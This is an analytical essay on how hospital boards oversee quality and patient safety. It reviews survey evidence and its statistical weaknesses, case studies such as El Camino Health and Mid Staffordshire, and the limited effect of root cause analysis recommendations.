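Boards that paid more attention to quality had managers who monitored it better, and boards that made better use of clinical data had managers who were better at setting targets and running operations. Board oversight could plausibly improve management, because a board that asks for infection rates every month gives managers a reason to collect them. But capable managers can also supply their board with good data, which makes the directors look better at using it.

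This study quantified a link between boards and quality of care, but Daley Ullem and colleagues say that neither it nor Jha and Epstein's study proved cause. Tsai told Boivin that it was unclear exactly how boards affect clinical performance. Relias Media was therefore wrong to announce that the influence of boards had been "proven" as well as "quantified".

### Competent boards without better outcomes

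In *Do Hospital Boards matter for better, safer, patient care?*, Mannion and colleagues (2017) surveyed 334 board members at 95 acute hospital trusts in England, about two-thirds of the country's acute trusts. (A trust is a public body that runs one or more hospitals.) Respondents agreed or disagreed with 65 statements about how capable their board was, for example at analysing complex problems or planning for the long term.

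The researchers first compared these ratings with the national survey of health service staff. Where board members rated their board more highly, more staff felt safe raising concerns and more were confident that the organisation would address them. Seven other questions, on matters such as blame and feedback after errors, had no significant link to the ratings, though all seven associations were in the expected direction. If the nine questions were independent, at least two would be significant by chance about 7% of the time. The same staff answered all nine, so the questions were not independent, and this is suggestive evidence at best.

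If the link with staff confidence is real, it would matter because directors can act only on problems that somebody reports. A competent board might make staff more willing to speak up. Alternatively, working in a well-run trust might both make staff willing to speak up and give directors good reason to think well of themselves.

Mannion and colleagues then tested the ratings against 13 measures of safety and quality. Only one, the rate of infection with the bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*, was significantly associated with the board's overall score. With 13 independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 49% chance of at least one significant result even if boards have no influence. The other coefficients were small and varied in sign.

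The American findings could still hold. With 95 trusts, the study could have missed a modest effect, and it relied on board members' ratings of their own boards' competence, whereas the American surveys asked about specific practices such as setting goals. The researchers also suspect that their outcome measures were too broad to pick up a board's influence. But the study had more respondents per board than the American surveys and used a tested questionnaire, and it still found almost no sign of that influence in patient outcomes.

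### What the reviews found

Millar, Mannion and colleagues (2013) reviewed 122 papers on hospital boards and called the field "relatively inchoate". They found clear differences between the boards of high- and low-performing hospitals, and support for committed leadership, measurable goals and well-informed directors. But most of the literature was unsuited to showing what boards achieve. Much of the empirical work was recent, American and based on surveys taken at a single point in time.

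Parand and colleagues used narrower selection criteria and covered managers as well as boards. They screened 15,447 titles and abstracts, read 423 papers in full and kept 19 studies. Five used objective measures of care or its outcomes, and the rest relied on what managers and directors said about their own or their colleagues' work. Only one study reported adequate controls for other differences between hospitals that might explain the results.

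The reviewers counted six studies suggesting that managers or boards improved quality and six suggesting that they had little influence, none or a harmful one. Three studies appear in both groups because they tested several practices and only some showed a link. Jiang and colleagues' 2009 paper is one of the three, so citing it only for its result on the quality committee leaves out its other findings.

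The review appeared in 2014, but its search ended in November 2010, so it does not cover the work of Tsai or of Mannion. Later summaries have not changed the conclusions much. *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, a study of eight Australian public hospitals, describes the link that earlier studies found between board engagement and quality as generally small but significant and positive. That description fits the American surveys but overstates the English results.

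Researchers have found similar links in very different health systems. In Ethiopia, *Implementation of hospital governing boards* reports that hospitals met more of the national management standards if their boards reviewed performance at least quarterly, paid their members, or decided which services to outsource. Quarterly reviews could plausibly help a hospital meet standards. Outsourcing decisions seem less likely to help directly, and may instead be a sign that a board is more active in general.

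### Why a better hospital may have a better board

A survey can find a quality committee and low mortality at the same hospital even if the committee has never changed a decision. The hospital's patients may do well because it has plenty of money, a capable chief executive and enough nurses, and its board may have set up the committee because it had no financial crisis to deal with. Mannion and colleagues accept that good performance may shape governance as much as the reverse.

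Bias can also make committees look less useful than they are. A board may create a committee because a scandal has exposed bad care. For the first few years, that hospital would have a committee and poor results, even if the committee was saving lives. Researchers cannot tell how large either bias is without knowing when each committee began and how the hospital was doing beforehand.

Boards with a quality committee also tend to follow other good practices. AHRQ reports that in the 2006 survey, 90% of boards with a committee set strategic goals for quality, against 68% of boards without one. They were also more likely to use dashboards (91% against 79%) and to help set the hospital's quality agenda (72% against 53%). Comparing hospitals with and without a committee therefore also means comparing hospitals that follow many good practices with hospitals that follow fewer. The 2009 figures in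 the table do not separate the effects of these practices, so adding up the gaps would not give a reliable estimate of what a hospital would gain by adopting five of them.

Survey answers also depend on who gives them. Chief executives have reasons to flatter their boards, and chairs have reasons to flatter the hospital. In one study of 30 hospitals that Parand and colleagues include, chief executives put the share of board meetings devoted to quality at 35%, while the chairs of the same boards put it at 27%. Random errors like these usually hide real links between board oversight and better care. But if people at successful hospitals rate everything about the organisation more highly, including its board, their answers will show links that don't exist.

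A stronger study would follow hospitals for several years, record when each board adopted a practice, and compare the change in that hospital's results with the change at similar hospitals that had not adopted it. An even better study would offer a group of boards help with a new reporting system in random order, and compare those already offered help with those still waiting. Only one of the 19 studies in Parand and colleagues' review followed its subjects over time. It examined a quality programme among 35 middle managers at one Australian hospital, so it provides little evidence about boards.

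### Twenty-seven practices out of 95

Researchers who test enough board practices will find some that are correlated with better care by chance. The Governance Institute's later work shows how serious this problem can be. *Making a Difference in the Boardroom* (Stepnick, 2014) reports an analysis of the Institute's 2013 survey, which 540 boards answered. These boards oversaw 763 hospitals, 486 of which had adequate data on quality.

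The analysts used scores from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans, to compare the top quarter of hospitals with the bottom quarter. Of the 95 board practices in the survey, 27 were significantly more common among the top hospitals on at least one of three scores: process of care, clinical outcomes (deaths from three conditions within 30 days) and a total score.

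Luck could explain more of these results than it first appears, because the institute accepted results at the 10% level and gave each practice three chances to succeed. At the usual 5% level, with one independent test per practice, luck alone would produce about five significant results out of 95, far fewer than the institute found.

Stepnick does not report whether the tests were one-sided or two-sided, which affects how many practices would appear helpful by chance. A two-sided test covers differences in either direction, so at the 10% level a useless practice has a 5% chance of appearing helpful on any one score. Its chance of appearing helpful on at least one of three independent scores is 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 14%. If all 95 practices were useless, about 14 would therefore appear helpful. A one-sided test counts only benefits, which raises the chance for each practice to 1 −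 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 27%, and the expected number to about 26, so luck could account for almost all of the 27 apparent successes.

The three scores are not independent, because process of care makes up 45% of the total score and clinical outcomes another 25%. Counting individual results avoids part of this problem, since overlap between tests does not change the average number of flukes. Of the 285 tests (95 practices on three scores), 40 had favourable results. Chance would produce about 14 with two-sided tests, or 28 or 29 with one-sided tests. So chance probably does not explain all 40, but the real associations could be a minority of them, and the analysis does not identify which ones they are.

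Repeating the analysis should help rule out flukes, which are unlikely to occur twice. An earlier round in 2012 had linked 14 practices to process of care, but only two of them were among the 27. Two lists of those lengths drawn at random from the same 95 practices would share about four. Stepnick attributes the poor overlap to changes in the scores, the survey and the boards. Those changes may explain some of it, but a practice that helps only under one year's scoring rules is not much use to a board.

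Many of the practices on the list also seem to be signs of a well-run hospital rather than causes of good care. Only five of the 27 concern oversight of quality. Among hospitals with the best clinical outcomes, 39.6% had a written policy on the board's role in fundraising, against 27.2% of those with the worst. Such a policy is unlikely to help heart attack patients survive. More likely, prosperous and orderly hospitals have both better outcomes and more written policies. Leaders of four high-scoring hospitals told the institute they doubted that the audit and general governance practices it had identified had much direct effect. They thought that boards which are good at overseeing quality tend to be thorough about everything.

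The institute left a fourth score, for patients' experience of care, out of its count of 27. That score was linked to 24 practices, and for 16 of them the hospitals that followed the practice did worse. Chance alone would have produced nine or ten links at the 10% level, split about evenly between better and worse. The excess suggests that hospitals with formal governance differ from others in some way that also lowers patients' ratings, perhaps by being larger. The institute says it does not believe that the 16 practices harm patients' experience, and it is probably right. But the favourable results came from the same method and should be treated with the same caution.

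A few findings are better supported than the rest. Both of the institute's rounds linked better care to requiring major clinical programmes to meet quality criteria. *Enhancing board oversight on quality of hospital care* (2012), an analysis of a 2007 survey covering 445 hospitals, found a link for new programmes too. It also linked better care to setting some goals at the theoretical ideal, such as no infections, and that link appeared again in 2014.

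The evidence is broadest for judging executives on quality. Jiang and colleagues found a link in 2009, and the institute found one again in its 2013 data, where 93.8% of hospitals with the best total scores used clinical or safety goals to evaluate the chief executive, compared with 81.0% of those with the worst. A 2006 study of 413 hospitals, included in Parand and colleagues' review, found better results where executives' pay depended partly on improving quality. The practice also has an obvious mechanism, since it gives the chief executive a personal reason to act. But even though the surveys agree, better hospitals may be more willing to be judged on their results, or chief executives may accept such terms more readily when they expect to do well.

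### When nearly every board has a committee

A quality committee is not among the 27 practices, although earlier studies had found it to be one of the clearest markers of a good hospital. Part of the reason may be that committees became so common that having one does little to distinguish one health system from another. By 2010, 88% of chief executives in a survey of American health systems included by Parand and colleagues said that a standing board committee oversaw quality and safety. The 2006 figure of 61% came from a mixed group of hospitals and systems, so the two numbers do not measure a trend.

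As more boards create quality committees, the link between having one and giving good care could also weaken. The first boards may have created them because they cared about quality, while later boards may have copied their neighbours or followed official advice. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, says that full boards often approve the committee's minutes as a consent item, with little or no discussion. The Governance Institute's *Maximizing the Effectiveness of the Board's Quality Committee* calls the typical committee "often ineffective".

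Main Line Health, a hospital group near Philadelphia and one of the four high scorers that Stepnick describes, had a quality committee that met six times a year for up to three hours. Doctors and nurses often presented their own cases and figures, and the directors questioned them in detail. A survey question about whether a board has a quality committee would not distinguish Main Line's board from one that approves its committee's minutes without reading them.

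## How do effective hospital boards use the safety reports they receive?

Effective boards ask what managers are doing about a bad figure, compare it with other hospitals' figures, and check managers' accounts against what patients and staff say. Much of the evidence comes from researchers who sat in on board meetings, and it is better evidence of how boards behave than of whether patients benefit.

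### Fifteen boards at work

*How do hospital boards govern for quality improvement?* (Jones, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2017) studied 15 healthcare organisations in England between 2014 and 2016. Twelve provided acute hospital care, two mental health care and one community care. The researchers watched two public board meetings at each organisation, about 60 hours in total, and read board papers, minutes and annual quality reports. They also held 65 interviews with board members at eight of the organisations.

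The study was about quality improvement, the use of systematic methods to keep making care better. Quality assurance checks that care meets a minimum standard. A board that learns its hospital's infection rate is within the national limit has received assurance. It is working on improvement if it asks why one ward has twice as many infections as another and what that ward will change.

A researcher rated each board high, medium or low on 22 questions in eight areas, and combined the answers into an overall rating of the board's "maturity". Five of the questions show what the researchers were looking for:

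| Question | High rating | Low rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often does the board look at current performance? | Every month, with well-informed questions | Rarely, with limited understanding |
| Do the data lead to action? | Clear actions follow | Little sign of any |
| Does the board compare itself with other organisations? | Often | Seldom |
| What kinds of data does it consider? | Figures and people's accounts | Figures only |
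| How do members question one another? | Probing questions, with support and advice | Repetitive questions that settle nothing |

Of the 15 boards, five scored high overall, eight scored in the middle and two scored low. All five high scorers did well at knowing current performance, questioning one another, and balancing safety with patients' experience and the effectiveness of treatment. Only one board scored high on using data, so even good boards struggled with this.

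All the boards received a lot of data, and one member described the feeling as "drowning". At the high-scoring organisations, reports showed related figures together, such as staffing levels and patients' experience, and linked them to actions that the board then followed up. Low-scoring boards received thick reports that covered each subject separately and led to no particular action.

High-scoring and low-scoring boards also had different conversations. When one high-scoring board discussed how well it used its operating theatres, the chair asked which hospitals did this well and whom the board could talk to. At a low-scoring organisation, a newly appointed chair told an executive that the board needed realistic forecasts, not "wishful thinking".

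High-scoring boards often spent little time on their quality committee's report, discussing only the items the committee had singled out and accepting the rest without discussion. To an observer, this could look much like a board approving its committee's minutes without reading them. The difference should be that the committee has studied the details and chosen the right items. At one low-scoring organisation, the last three committee meetings were invalid because too few members attended, so the full board had to discuss quality itself. But Jones and colleagues did not observe any committee meetings, so they could not check whether the high-scoring boards were right to trust their committees.

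Some of the findings also follow from the design of the rating scale. For example, highly rated boards prioritized quality improvement, but this priority was one of the eight areas that determined the rating.

The finding about doctors and nurses is more informative because the scale did not cover them. The high-scoring boards had at least three members with clinical backgrounds, more than the others. Their medical and nursing directors explained why figures had changed and added what they had seen on the wards. Every board in the study had clinicians, so having the right job title was not enough. One nursing director spoke at length about her familiarity with patient care in a way that discouraged questions.

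Jones and colleagues cite an analysis by Veronesi and colleagues (2013) that followed hospitals over time and suggested that clinicians on the board contributed to good performance, rather than better hospitals simply attracting more clinicians to their boards. *Roles and behaviours of diligent and dynamic healthcare boards* also reports strong nurse leadership at four of six English organisations, where one chief nurse described her role as "pricking the conscience of the board continuously".

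### How often boards see quality data

Some boards rarely see formal reports. *Do European hospitals have quality and safety governance systems and structures in place?* (Shaw, Kutryba and colleagues, 2009) describes visits by experienced hospital inspectors to 89 European hospitals in early 2007. The inspectors relied mainly on documents, which makes their findings more trustworthy than directors' descriptions of themselves. Only 43% of the hospitals largely or fully met the criterion that the governing body receives formal reports on quality and safety, and 12% did so for the results of staff surveys.

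Of the 73 hospitals that had a quality committee, about a third could not show that the committee had met at least three times in the previous year. These were not necessarily board committees. The researchers chose hospitals with either very developed or very undeveloped quality systems, so the study's percentages do not represent European hospitals in general.

In a Canadian survey by Baker and colleagues (2010), included in Parand and colleagues' review, 43% of boards said they addressed quality and safety at every meeting, and a third spent at least a quarter of their time on it. The amount of time may matter. Jha and Epstein's American survey linked better care to boards that spent at least a fifth of their time on quality, and Vaughn, Koepke and colleagues (2006) found better results where boards spent more than a quarter.

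Those thresholds are poor targets, though, because a board can spend an hour listening to a presentation without asking a question. On Jones and colleagues' scale, a board gets credit for spending most of its meeting on improvement, but also for leaving most of that work to a committee. The case for monthly reports is even weaker, because the researchers included monthly review in their definition of a good board and did not test it against patients' results.

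### What one committee receives

El Camino Health, which runs hospitals in Mountain View and Los Gatos, California, publishes much of what its quality committee reads. El Camino Health's *Agenda* (2026), the 42 pages of public papers for the committee's meeting on June 1, 2026, includes a dashboard of 18 measures that staff update every month, with a note from management on each.

The agenda for the two-hour meeting allowed 20 minutes for a report on health equity, ten for a patient's story and ten for the dashboard of 18 measures. Serious safety events had five minutes, as a spoken report in a closed session. Directors can't examine 18 measures in ten minutes, so they have to decide which ones need attention.

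In May the members had done this well. They noticed that the share of patients returning to hospital within 30 days, though still close to its target, had been rising for several months. The minutes record that management was to find the cause and bring a breakdown by type of patient to the June meeting, and the analysis is on the June agenda. By then the rate was 11.1%, against a target of no more than 10.6%.

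However, that figure covered only patients who left hospital up to January, at least four months before the directors discussed it, so even a monthly dashboard can contain old data. There were also smaller inconsistencies. The year's limit for urinary catheter infections was 12 in management's note and 13 on the dashboard, and the entry on caesarean births gave two different end dates for its data.

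The caesarean rate among first-time mothers with a single, full-term, head-down baby was 26.5%, above the target of 23.9%. In May, the committee discussed whether the target still suited the hospital's patients, and the chief quality officer agreed to ask the clinical team.

The question was reasonable because management reported that similar Californian hospitals were struggling too. But El Camino Hospital's *Agenda* (2020), from the same committee six years earlier, shows the same target and a rate of 24.3%. The rate was already too high then and had since risen. Directors who compare only this year with last year would miss that and might relax a target that the hospital should be trying harder to meet.

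The full board receives less information, and less often. Its quarterly dashboard has 17 measures (Mallur, 2026, *STEEEP Dashboard through December 2025*). A quarterly summary is safe only if the committee knows which problems cannot wait for the next one. Elizabeth Mort, chief medical officer of the Joint Commission, advises committees to define these problems in their charters (Mort, 2026, *Quality Committees Matter More During Times Like These*). Her recommendation is expert advice, not a research finding.

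### Bad months and bad trends

Monthly safety figures rise and fall by chance, so a board that demands an explanation for every rise will get explanations for some that had no particular cause, and staff will waste time producing them. But if the board dismisses every rise as chance, it will miss the start of a real problem.

A control chart helps a board tell a real change from ordinary variation. It plots a measure over time, with a line at the average and limits above and below it that ordinary variation should seldom cross. A point outside the limits, or a long run of points on one side of the average, suggests that something has changed.

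El Camino Hospital used such charts in 2020, with limits two standard deviations from the average. In December 2019, three patients caught the bowel infection *Clostridioides difficile* in its hospitals, out of seven in the half-year. The rate for the month was 3.5 per 10,000 patient days, two and a half times the half-year figure, but it was below the upper limit of 4.4 and so counted as normal variation.

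But the notes beside the chart describe two lapses. Staff put one patient in a room whose previous occupant had the infection, without first disinfecting the room with ultraviolet light. Another patient had a positive screening result on admission but waited four days for the right test. A control chart can show whether the overall rate has changed, but not whether staff could have prevented a particular case. Boards therefore need to hear about serious individual failures even when the chart shows no change.

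The choice of limits also affects how many false alarms a board sees. If a measure follows a bell curve, about 5% of months will fall outside limits of two standard deviations by chance. If the 13 measures on the 2020 dashboard varied independently, at least one would give a false alarm in about 45% of months. The more common limits of three standard deviations would reduce that to about 3%, but the board would be slower to notice a real decline.

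The infection charts in the 2026 papers show monthly counts and a running total against a yearly limit, but no control limits. Readers can easily see whether the hospital will meet its target, but it is harder to tell whether care has changed. *C. difficile* infections and bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes into large veins) were both on target, but only the *C. difficile* figures had clearly improved. There were seven *C. difficile* infections in ten months, compared with 28 in the whole previous year, and chance is very unlikely to explain so large a fall. There were three central-line infections in ten months, compared with four the year before, which is practically the same rate.

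### Why directors think their hospital is above average

In a 2012 survey of health service boards in Victoria, Australia, virtually all respondents thought the care at their service was as good as or better than at the typical one. Many could have been right, but some services must have been worse than typical, and hardly any of their directors seem to have known it.

Directors also rate their own oversight highly. In Baker's Canadian survey, 55% of chairs called their board very or extremely effective at overseeing quality and safety, and another 40% called it somewhat effective. Like the American and English chairs who overrated their hospitals, they had little to compare themselves with, because most directors know one hospital well and learn about it largely from the people who run it.

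Outside benchmarks let directors compare their hospital's results with those of others. In December 2019, members of the El Camino committee worried about the number of women with severe tears after giving birth, and asked for regional figures. Management reported a rate of 4% at the Mountain View hospital, compared with 5.1% for the county. The comparison made the figure much less alarming, but the hospital still set a goal of reducing the tears that occurred when doctors used instruments.

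Benchmarks can also make a board complacent, since a hospital can be better than its neighbours and still harm patients it could have protected. No dashboard covers everything. Mort points out that quality has no single figure like a company's profit margin, and that hospitals choose many of their own measures. She suggests that boards ask at every meeting which important risk is missing from the dashboard.

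A board's job is harder when managers say the measure itself is wrong. At the same December meeting, the El Camino committee asked about four deaths among surgical patients with treatable complications. The chief medical officer replied that the indicator was controversial, partly because it counted conditions some patients had before their operations. He advised against giving it "excessive attention".

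He may well have been right, but directors cannot settle the point by reading a memo from the executive responsible for the care. He also agreed to go through the four deaths with them, which was more useful because if a measure is flawed, the individual cases should show it.

### A board that relied on outside assurance

When figures showed high mortality at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, its leaders also blamed the measure, citing errors in how the hospital coded patients' conditions. A public inquiry led by Robert Francis later found serious failings in care.

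According to *Hospital board oversight of quality and safety* (Millar, Freeman and Mannion, 2015), the inquiry found that the board gave priority to national waiting-time targets while the trust had money problems and was cutting staff. Managers bullied people, morale was low, and staff came to accept poor standards. Groups within the hospital's divisions discussed and filtered safety information before it reached the board. Directors treated quality as the job of the medical or nursing director, not the whole board, and seldom challenged what they heard.

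The national regulator, then called the Healthcare Commission, had rated the trust "good", but the rating came from a self-assessment. Directors who took comfort from it were relying partly on the hospital's opinion of itself. An outside opinion is much more useful when the reviewer has collected some of the evidence independently.

The inquiry found that the board did not listen to concerns that patients and staff had raised. More committees might not have helped, because the trust did create new governance structures, which Millar and colleagues describe as an end in themselves.

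### Information that does not come through managers

The high-scoring boards in Jones and colleagues' study heard from people directly in several ways. One chair visited wards unannounced, and the chief executive of the same organisation read every letter of complaint. Another organisation had a forum of patients, staff and others that could change its plans. The organisation revised one plan after forum members disagreed with its focus and timing.

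Many boards also hear a patient's story at each meeting. Managers usually choose the story, so it can easily become promotion for the hospital. In late 2019, the El Camino committee asked for stories about care that had gone wrong, including problems that did not involve nurses. The June 2026 papers included one such story, about a man with a dangerously weakened aorta whose emergency repair was delayed while the supplier brought stents in several sizes. The hospital then arranged to send scans to the supplier electronically so that the right size could arrive sooner next time.

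Individual stories and ward visits can reveal problems that nobody is measuring, and directors can then ask for figures. One story cannot show how common a problem is, and a chair who visits a ward sees it for only an hour.

Too much checking may do harm. Millar and colleagues argue that when boards rely only on targets and monitoring, they can damage the trust that makes staff willing to speak openly. They would prefer boards to trust people who have earned it, with data that make their work visible. This is plausible, since a frightened manager has good reason to hide a bad result. But their evidence consists of ten interviews with officials, regulators and other specialists, which cannot show how much checking is too much. Mid Staffordshire had both bullying inside the hospital and too little challenge in the boardroom.

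### Can a board learn to do this?

Six of the 15 English organisations took part in a development programme called iQUASER, which began in July 2014 and lasted about ten months. Board members assessed their own organisation, then a few from each board attended a workshop and three follow-up sessions. Each organisation was to write a strategy for improving quality and carry out one organisation-wide project.

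Jones, Pomeroy and colleagues (2018) report mixed results from six organisations in *Explaining organisational responses to a board-level quality improvement intervention*. Two organisations changed how they worked in the intended way, and a third usefully adapted the programme to its own priorities. The programme had no positive effect at two others. The sixth used it mainly to prepare documents for an application to become a foundation trust, a status that brings more independence from central government.

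The organisations that gained nothing had other problems to deal with first. One was under special measures from the regulator and had cut all its clinical governance posts to save money. Its leaders were keen at first, but they had nobody to do the work. Another had a "good" rating from the regulator, yet its board mostly approved what executives had already decided. The trust's medical director called everything at board meetings "highly rehearsed", and the nursing director said of its oversight of quality, "I think we play at it".

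*A Board Level Intervention to Develop Organisation-Wide Quality Improvement Strategies* (Capelas Barbosa, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the six participating organisations with six similar ones that did not take part. Four of the participants made progress on a strategy, as did two of the others. This is weak evidence, because even if all six organisations that made progress would have done so without the programme, dividing the twelve at random would put at least four of them in the programme group 28% of the time.

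All six participants also became more like a high-performing organisation that the researchers used as a benchmark, while only two of the others did. But the benchmark's performance had slipped on one of the scales, which may have made it easier to resemble. The researchers had attended the programme's sessions, so they knew which organisations had taken part when they gave the final scores.

The programme cost an average of £23,496 per organisation, including staff time, which is very little for a hospital. The two organisations that took part most actively largely carried out their projects, while the two least active did nothing on theirs. Enthusiastic boards may have made better use of the programme, or they might have improved without it. The evaluation covered strategies and projects but did not measure whether patients were safer.

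## What happens to safety recommendations after hospitals accept them?

Hospitals carry out some of the safety recommendations they accept, but researchers have found little evidence that patients are safer afterwards. Estimates of the share carried out after serious accidents range from 45% to 70%. Most of the proposed changes rely on people to remember something or try harder. Outside bodies that make recommendations usually have no power to check what happened after the hospital replied.

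### How hospitals investigate serious harm

When care may have caused a death or serious injury, the standard response is a root cause analysis, a structured investigation of why it happened and how to stop it happening again. The method came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Joint Commission introduced it to health care in 1996, according to *Team experiences of the root cause analysis process after a sentinel event*, and has required it for the most serious events since 1997.

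*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes how one 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State investigated accidents. A member of the quality office led a team of six to eight people, including senior doctors and nurses from the departments involved. The team met once or twice, usually interviewed the staff concerned, and did the rest of its work by email and phone. The investigation took place within 30 to 60 days of the accident. The hospital then sent the report to its safety and risk committee, its board's quality committee and a state database.

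The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, ranks these teams' proposed actions by how much each one depends on people. RCA2, an American guide to improving these investigations, uses the same kind of ranking. The table gives a clinical example of each level. The strong example comes from *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (2025), and the other two come from the New York hospital.

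| Strength | Typical actions | Clinical example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Standard equipment, changes to the building, simpler processes, devices that prevent the error | The electronic record accepts a change to a patient's emergency-call thresholds only if a sufficiently senior doctor authorises it |
| Medium | Checklists, better software, more staff, training with simulations | Staff follow a written algorithm to decide whether an intensive care patient is stable enough to go for a scan |
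| Weak | Ordinary training, reminders | After the wrong patient has a lung scan, managers remind staff how to identify patients |

The thresholds in the strong example are readings, such as a very fast heart rate, at which staff must call for urgent help. Doctors sometimes adjust them for a patient whose normal readings are unusual, but a careless adjustment can mean that nobody calls when the patient gets worse. If the electronic form requires a senior doctor's approval, the safeguard works even when busy staff forget the rule.

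The ranking is an informed prediction based on experience in safety engineering. When Kellogg and her colleagues wrote, no trials had tested root cause analysis or the solutions it produces. A strong action can also create a new danger, for instance if an urgent change needs a senior doctor's approval and none is free. Some training is unavoidable, since staff have to learn to use new equipment. A long list of weak actions is therefore a bad sign, but it doesn't prove that care stayed as dangerous as before.

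### Few strong actions

The clearest figures on the strength of recommendations come from the Australian state of Victoria. In *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (2018), Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues graded all 1,137 recommendations from 227 investigations at 36 public health services between 2010 and 2015. They rated 8% as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak. In 72% of the investigations, the team made no strong recommendations. The study's main outcome was the strength of the recommendations, so it didn't establish how many the hospitals carried out or whether harm fell.

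Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, found much the same in a review of 11 studies from six countries and territories, covering 2,818 investigations at 171 hospitals. The review includes the studies by Hibbert and Kellogg, so it does not independently confirm either. The abstract gives the share of strong recommendations as under 7%, but that figure excludes recommendations that did not fit the ranking. The reviewers sorted 4,579 recommendations in all, of which 223 (4.9%) were strong. Only 16 were engineering controls that force people to do the safe thing, such as a connector that fits only the right tube.

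The New York hospital carried out 302 investigations between 2001 and 2008. In 196 of them, the team proposed no changes. The other 106 produced 499 proposals. (The paper's abstract gives 731, but 499 matches its table and its average of 4.7 proposals per investigation.) Kellogg and her colleagues sorted the proposals by type but did not grade their strength. Training was the most common type, at 20%. Training, policy reinforcement and counselling together made up 42% of the total, while changes to the physical surroundings or computer systems made up 9%. The researchers could classify another 17 proposals only as "vague".

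In one of the cases, staff left a surgical sponge inside a patient. The investigators concluded that the hospital's policy for counting sponges was "effective as written despite this occurrence". They blamed the accident partly on human error and proposed to emphasise the policy again at two staff meetings. But if the policy works only when nobody makes a mistake, repeating it will not do much to prevent another accident.

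Directors at this hospital received the reports through the board's quality committee. The study does not describe what the committee did with them, so its members may have challenged some of the weak proposals. But investigators kept proposing mostly training and procedural changes. This fits the American survey evidence that hospitals whose boards received reports of corrective actions did no better than other hospitals.

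### Why investigators settle for weak actions

Investigators may not think that reminders work well. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017), a critical essay, gives eight reasons why the method disappoints, several of which concern the people who do the work. Hospitals usually appoint local staff, who may have no training in accident investigation and have to keep working with the colleagues they interview. Investigators also have a deadline, 45 days in the United States and 60 in the United Kingdom, so finishing the report can become the goal.

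A team in that position may stop at a cause that everyone can accept. If nurses gave the wrong drug because two products look alike, the best solution may be to persuade the manufacturer to change the label. A hospital team cannot order that change, but it can quickly arrange a training session. Peerally and colleagues call this the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to an accident and none is responsible for removing its cause.

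The name "root cause analysis" also implies that each accident has one cause, and investigators who look for a single cause can easily end up blaming one person's mistake. Hospitals also tend to study accidents one at a time. If 20 teams each investigate a similar drug error, each might recommend more care, whereas one team reading all 20 reports might notice a problem with the labels.

Little is known about how teams turn the causes they identify into recommendations. None of the 11 studies in Lea and colleagues' review reported a specific tool or method for generating recommendations, and only one reported that the hospital had invited staff and patients' families to suggest them.

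### How much hospitals carry out, and whether harm falls

The 45% to 70% range comes from Peerally and colleagues, who took it from earlier studies and do not explain who decided that an action was complete. If managers reported on their own work, the share that someone independent could have verified may be lower.

Even at the higher figure, hospitals would make very few strong changes. Suppose they receive 100 recommendations, of which five are strong, as in Lea and colleagues' review. If they carry out strong recommendations as often as the rest, they will make two to four strong changes. The true number is probably lower, because strong changes such as rebuilding a room cost more than weaker ones such as holding a meeting.

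There is even less evidence on whether accepted recommendations reduce harm. Peerally and colleagues describe a hospital where a surgeon put the wrong lens in a patient's eye during a routine cataract operation. The surgeon had brought the right lens to the operating room, but an assistant had brought the wrong one. The hospital wrote a protocol making the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, trained staff, improved its paperwork and put up a poster about double checks. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital chose the wrong lens for another patient.

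The investigators named the presence of more than one lens as a cause. But none of the actions that Peerally and colleagues list would have kept a second lens out of the room, so the same accident could have happened even if the hospital had completed them all.

Staff at the New York hospital left sponges or other objects inside 25 patients over the eight years, and the hospital investigated each case. Kellogg and colleagues believe that such accidents kept happening because of the type and quality of the solutions that teams proposed. They may be right, but there were too few accidents to show it. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so if that figure held throughout, staff left something behind in roughly one operation in 11,000.

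At about three cases a year, even a very good solution would have been hard to detect. If a change had halved the rate midway through the eight years, with 25 cases in total, a standard statistical test comparing the two halves would have shown a significant difference only about 37% of the time. Boards have the same difficulty telling whether a recommendation has prevented a rare accident. They will often learn more by checking whether the hazard is still there, for instance by watching how staff count sponges.

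Lea and colleagues found little evidence that investigations or their recommendations made care better or safer, and newer work has not resolved the question. *Investigating the investigations* (2026) notes that suicides in hospital and operations on the wrong patient or body part continue in Australia despite strict oversight. *Exploring a root cause analysis team's experience with involving patients* (2026) notes that root cause analysis is still widely used and that its effect on repeat accidents is still in question.

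Current American guidance is meant to improve poor follow-up. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from a society of hospital risk managers, advises hospitals to make sure each action has an owner who knows about it. The team should meet again within 60 days to look at the data, design new actions if the first ones have not worked, and report unfinished ones to someone more senior. The hospital should then audit the plan until it can confirm 12 to 18 months of adherence. Staff can faithfully follow a protocol that doesn't work, so the advice to review repeat accidents as well is important.

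### Too much advice from outside

English hospitals also receive recommendations from regulators, public inquiries, professional colleges and many other bodies. A group of these bodies examined the results of these recommendations together. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety problems in English health care, reported the group's findings in *Recommendations but no action* (2024). Hospitals told the group they were "swamped". Some had received hundreds of recommendations, including duplicates and some that contradicted each other, and did not know where to start.

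The bodies that write safety recommendations rarely estimate the cost of carrying them out. HSSIB does not do cost-benefit analyses, partly because there are often several ways to solve a problem. Hospitals therefore tend to favour recommendations that they already have money for or that have political support. These may not be the ones that would prevent the most harm.

Hospitals also find it hard to refuse recommendations. A recommendation may be irrelevant to a hospital's patients or draw money away from something they need more, but managers fear that a refusal will look defensive. The hospital is therefore likely to accept the recommendation politely and then do little about it. An open refusal would be more useful, because the people who made the recommendation could then answer the objection or change their advice.

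*Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (Dash, 2025) shows how many safety recommendations have accumulated. The government had asked Penny Dash to examine six organisations concerned with safety, and she also looked at the many others around them. The Thirlwall Inquiry had counted more than 1,400 recommendations from 30 earlier inquiries over 30 years, including only those relevant to its terms of reference. Reviews of maternity care had produced more than 450 in five years.

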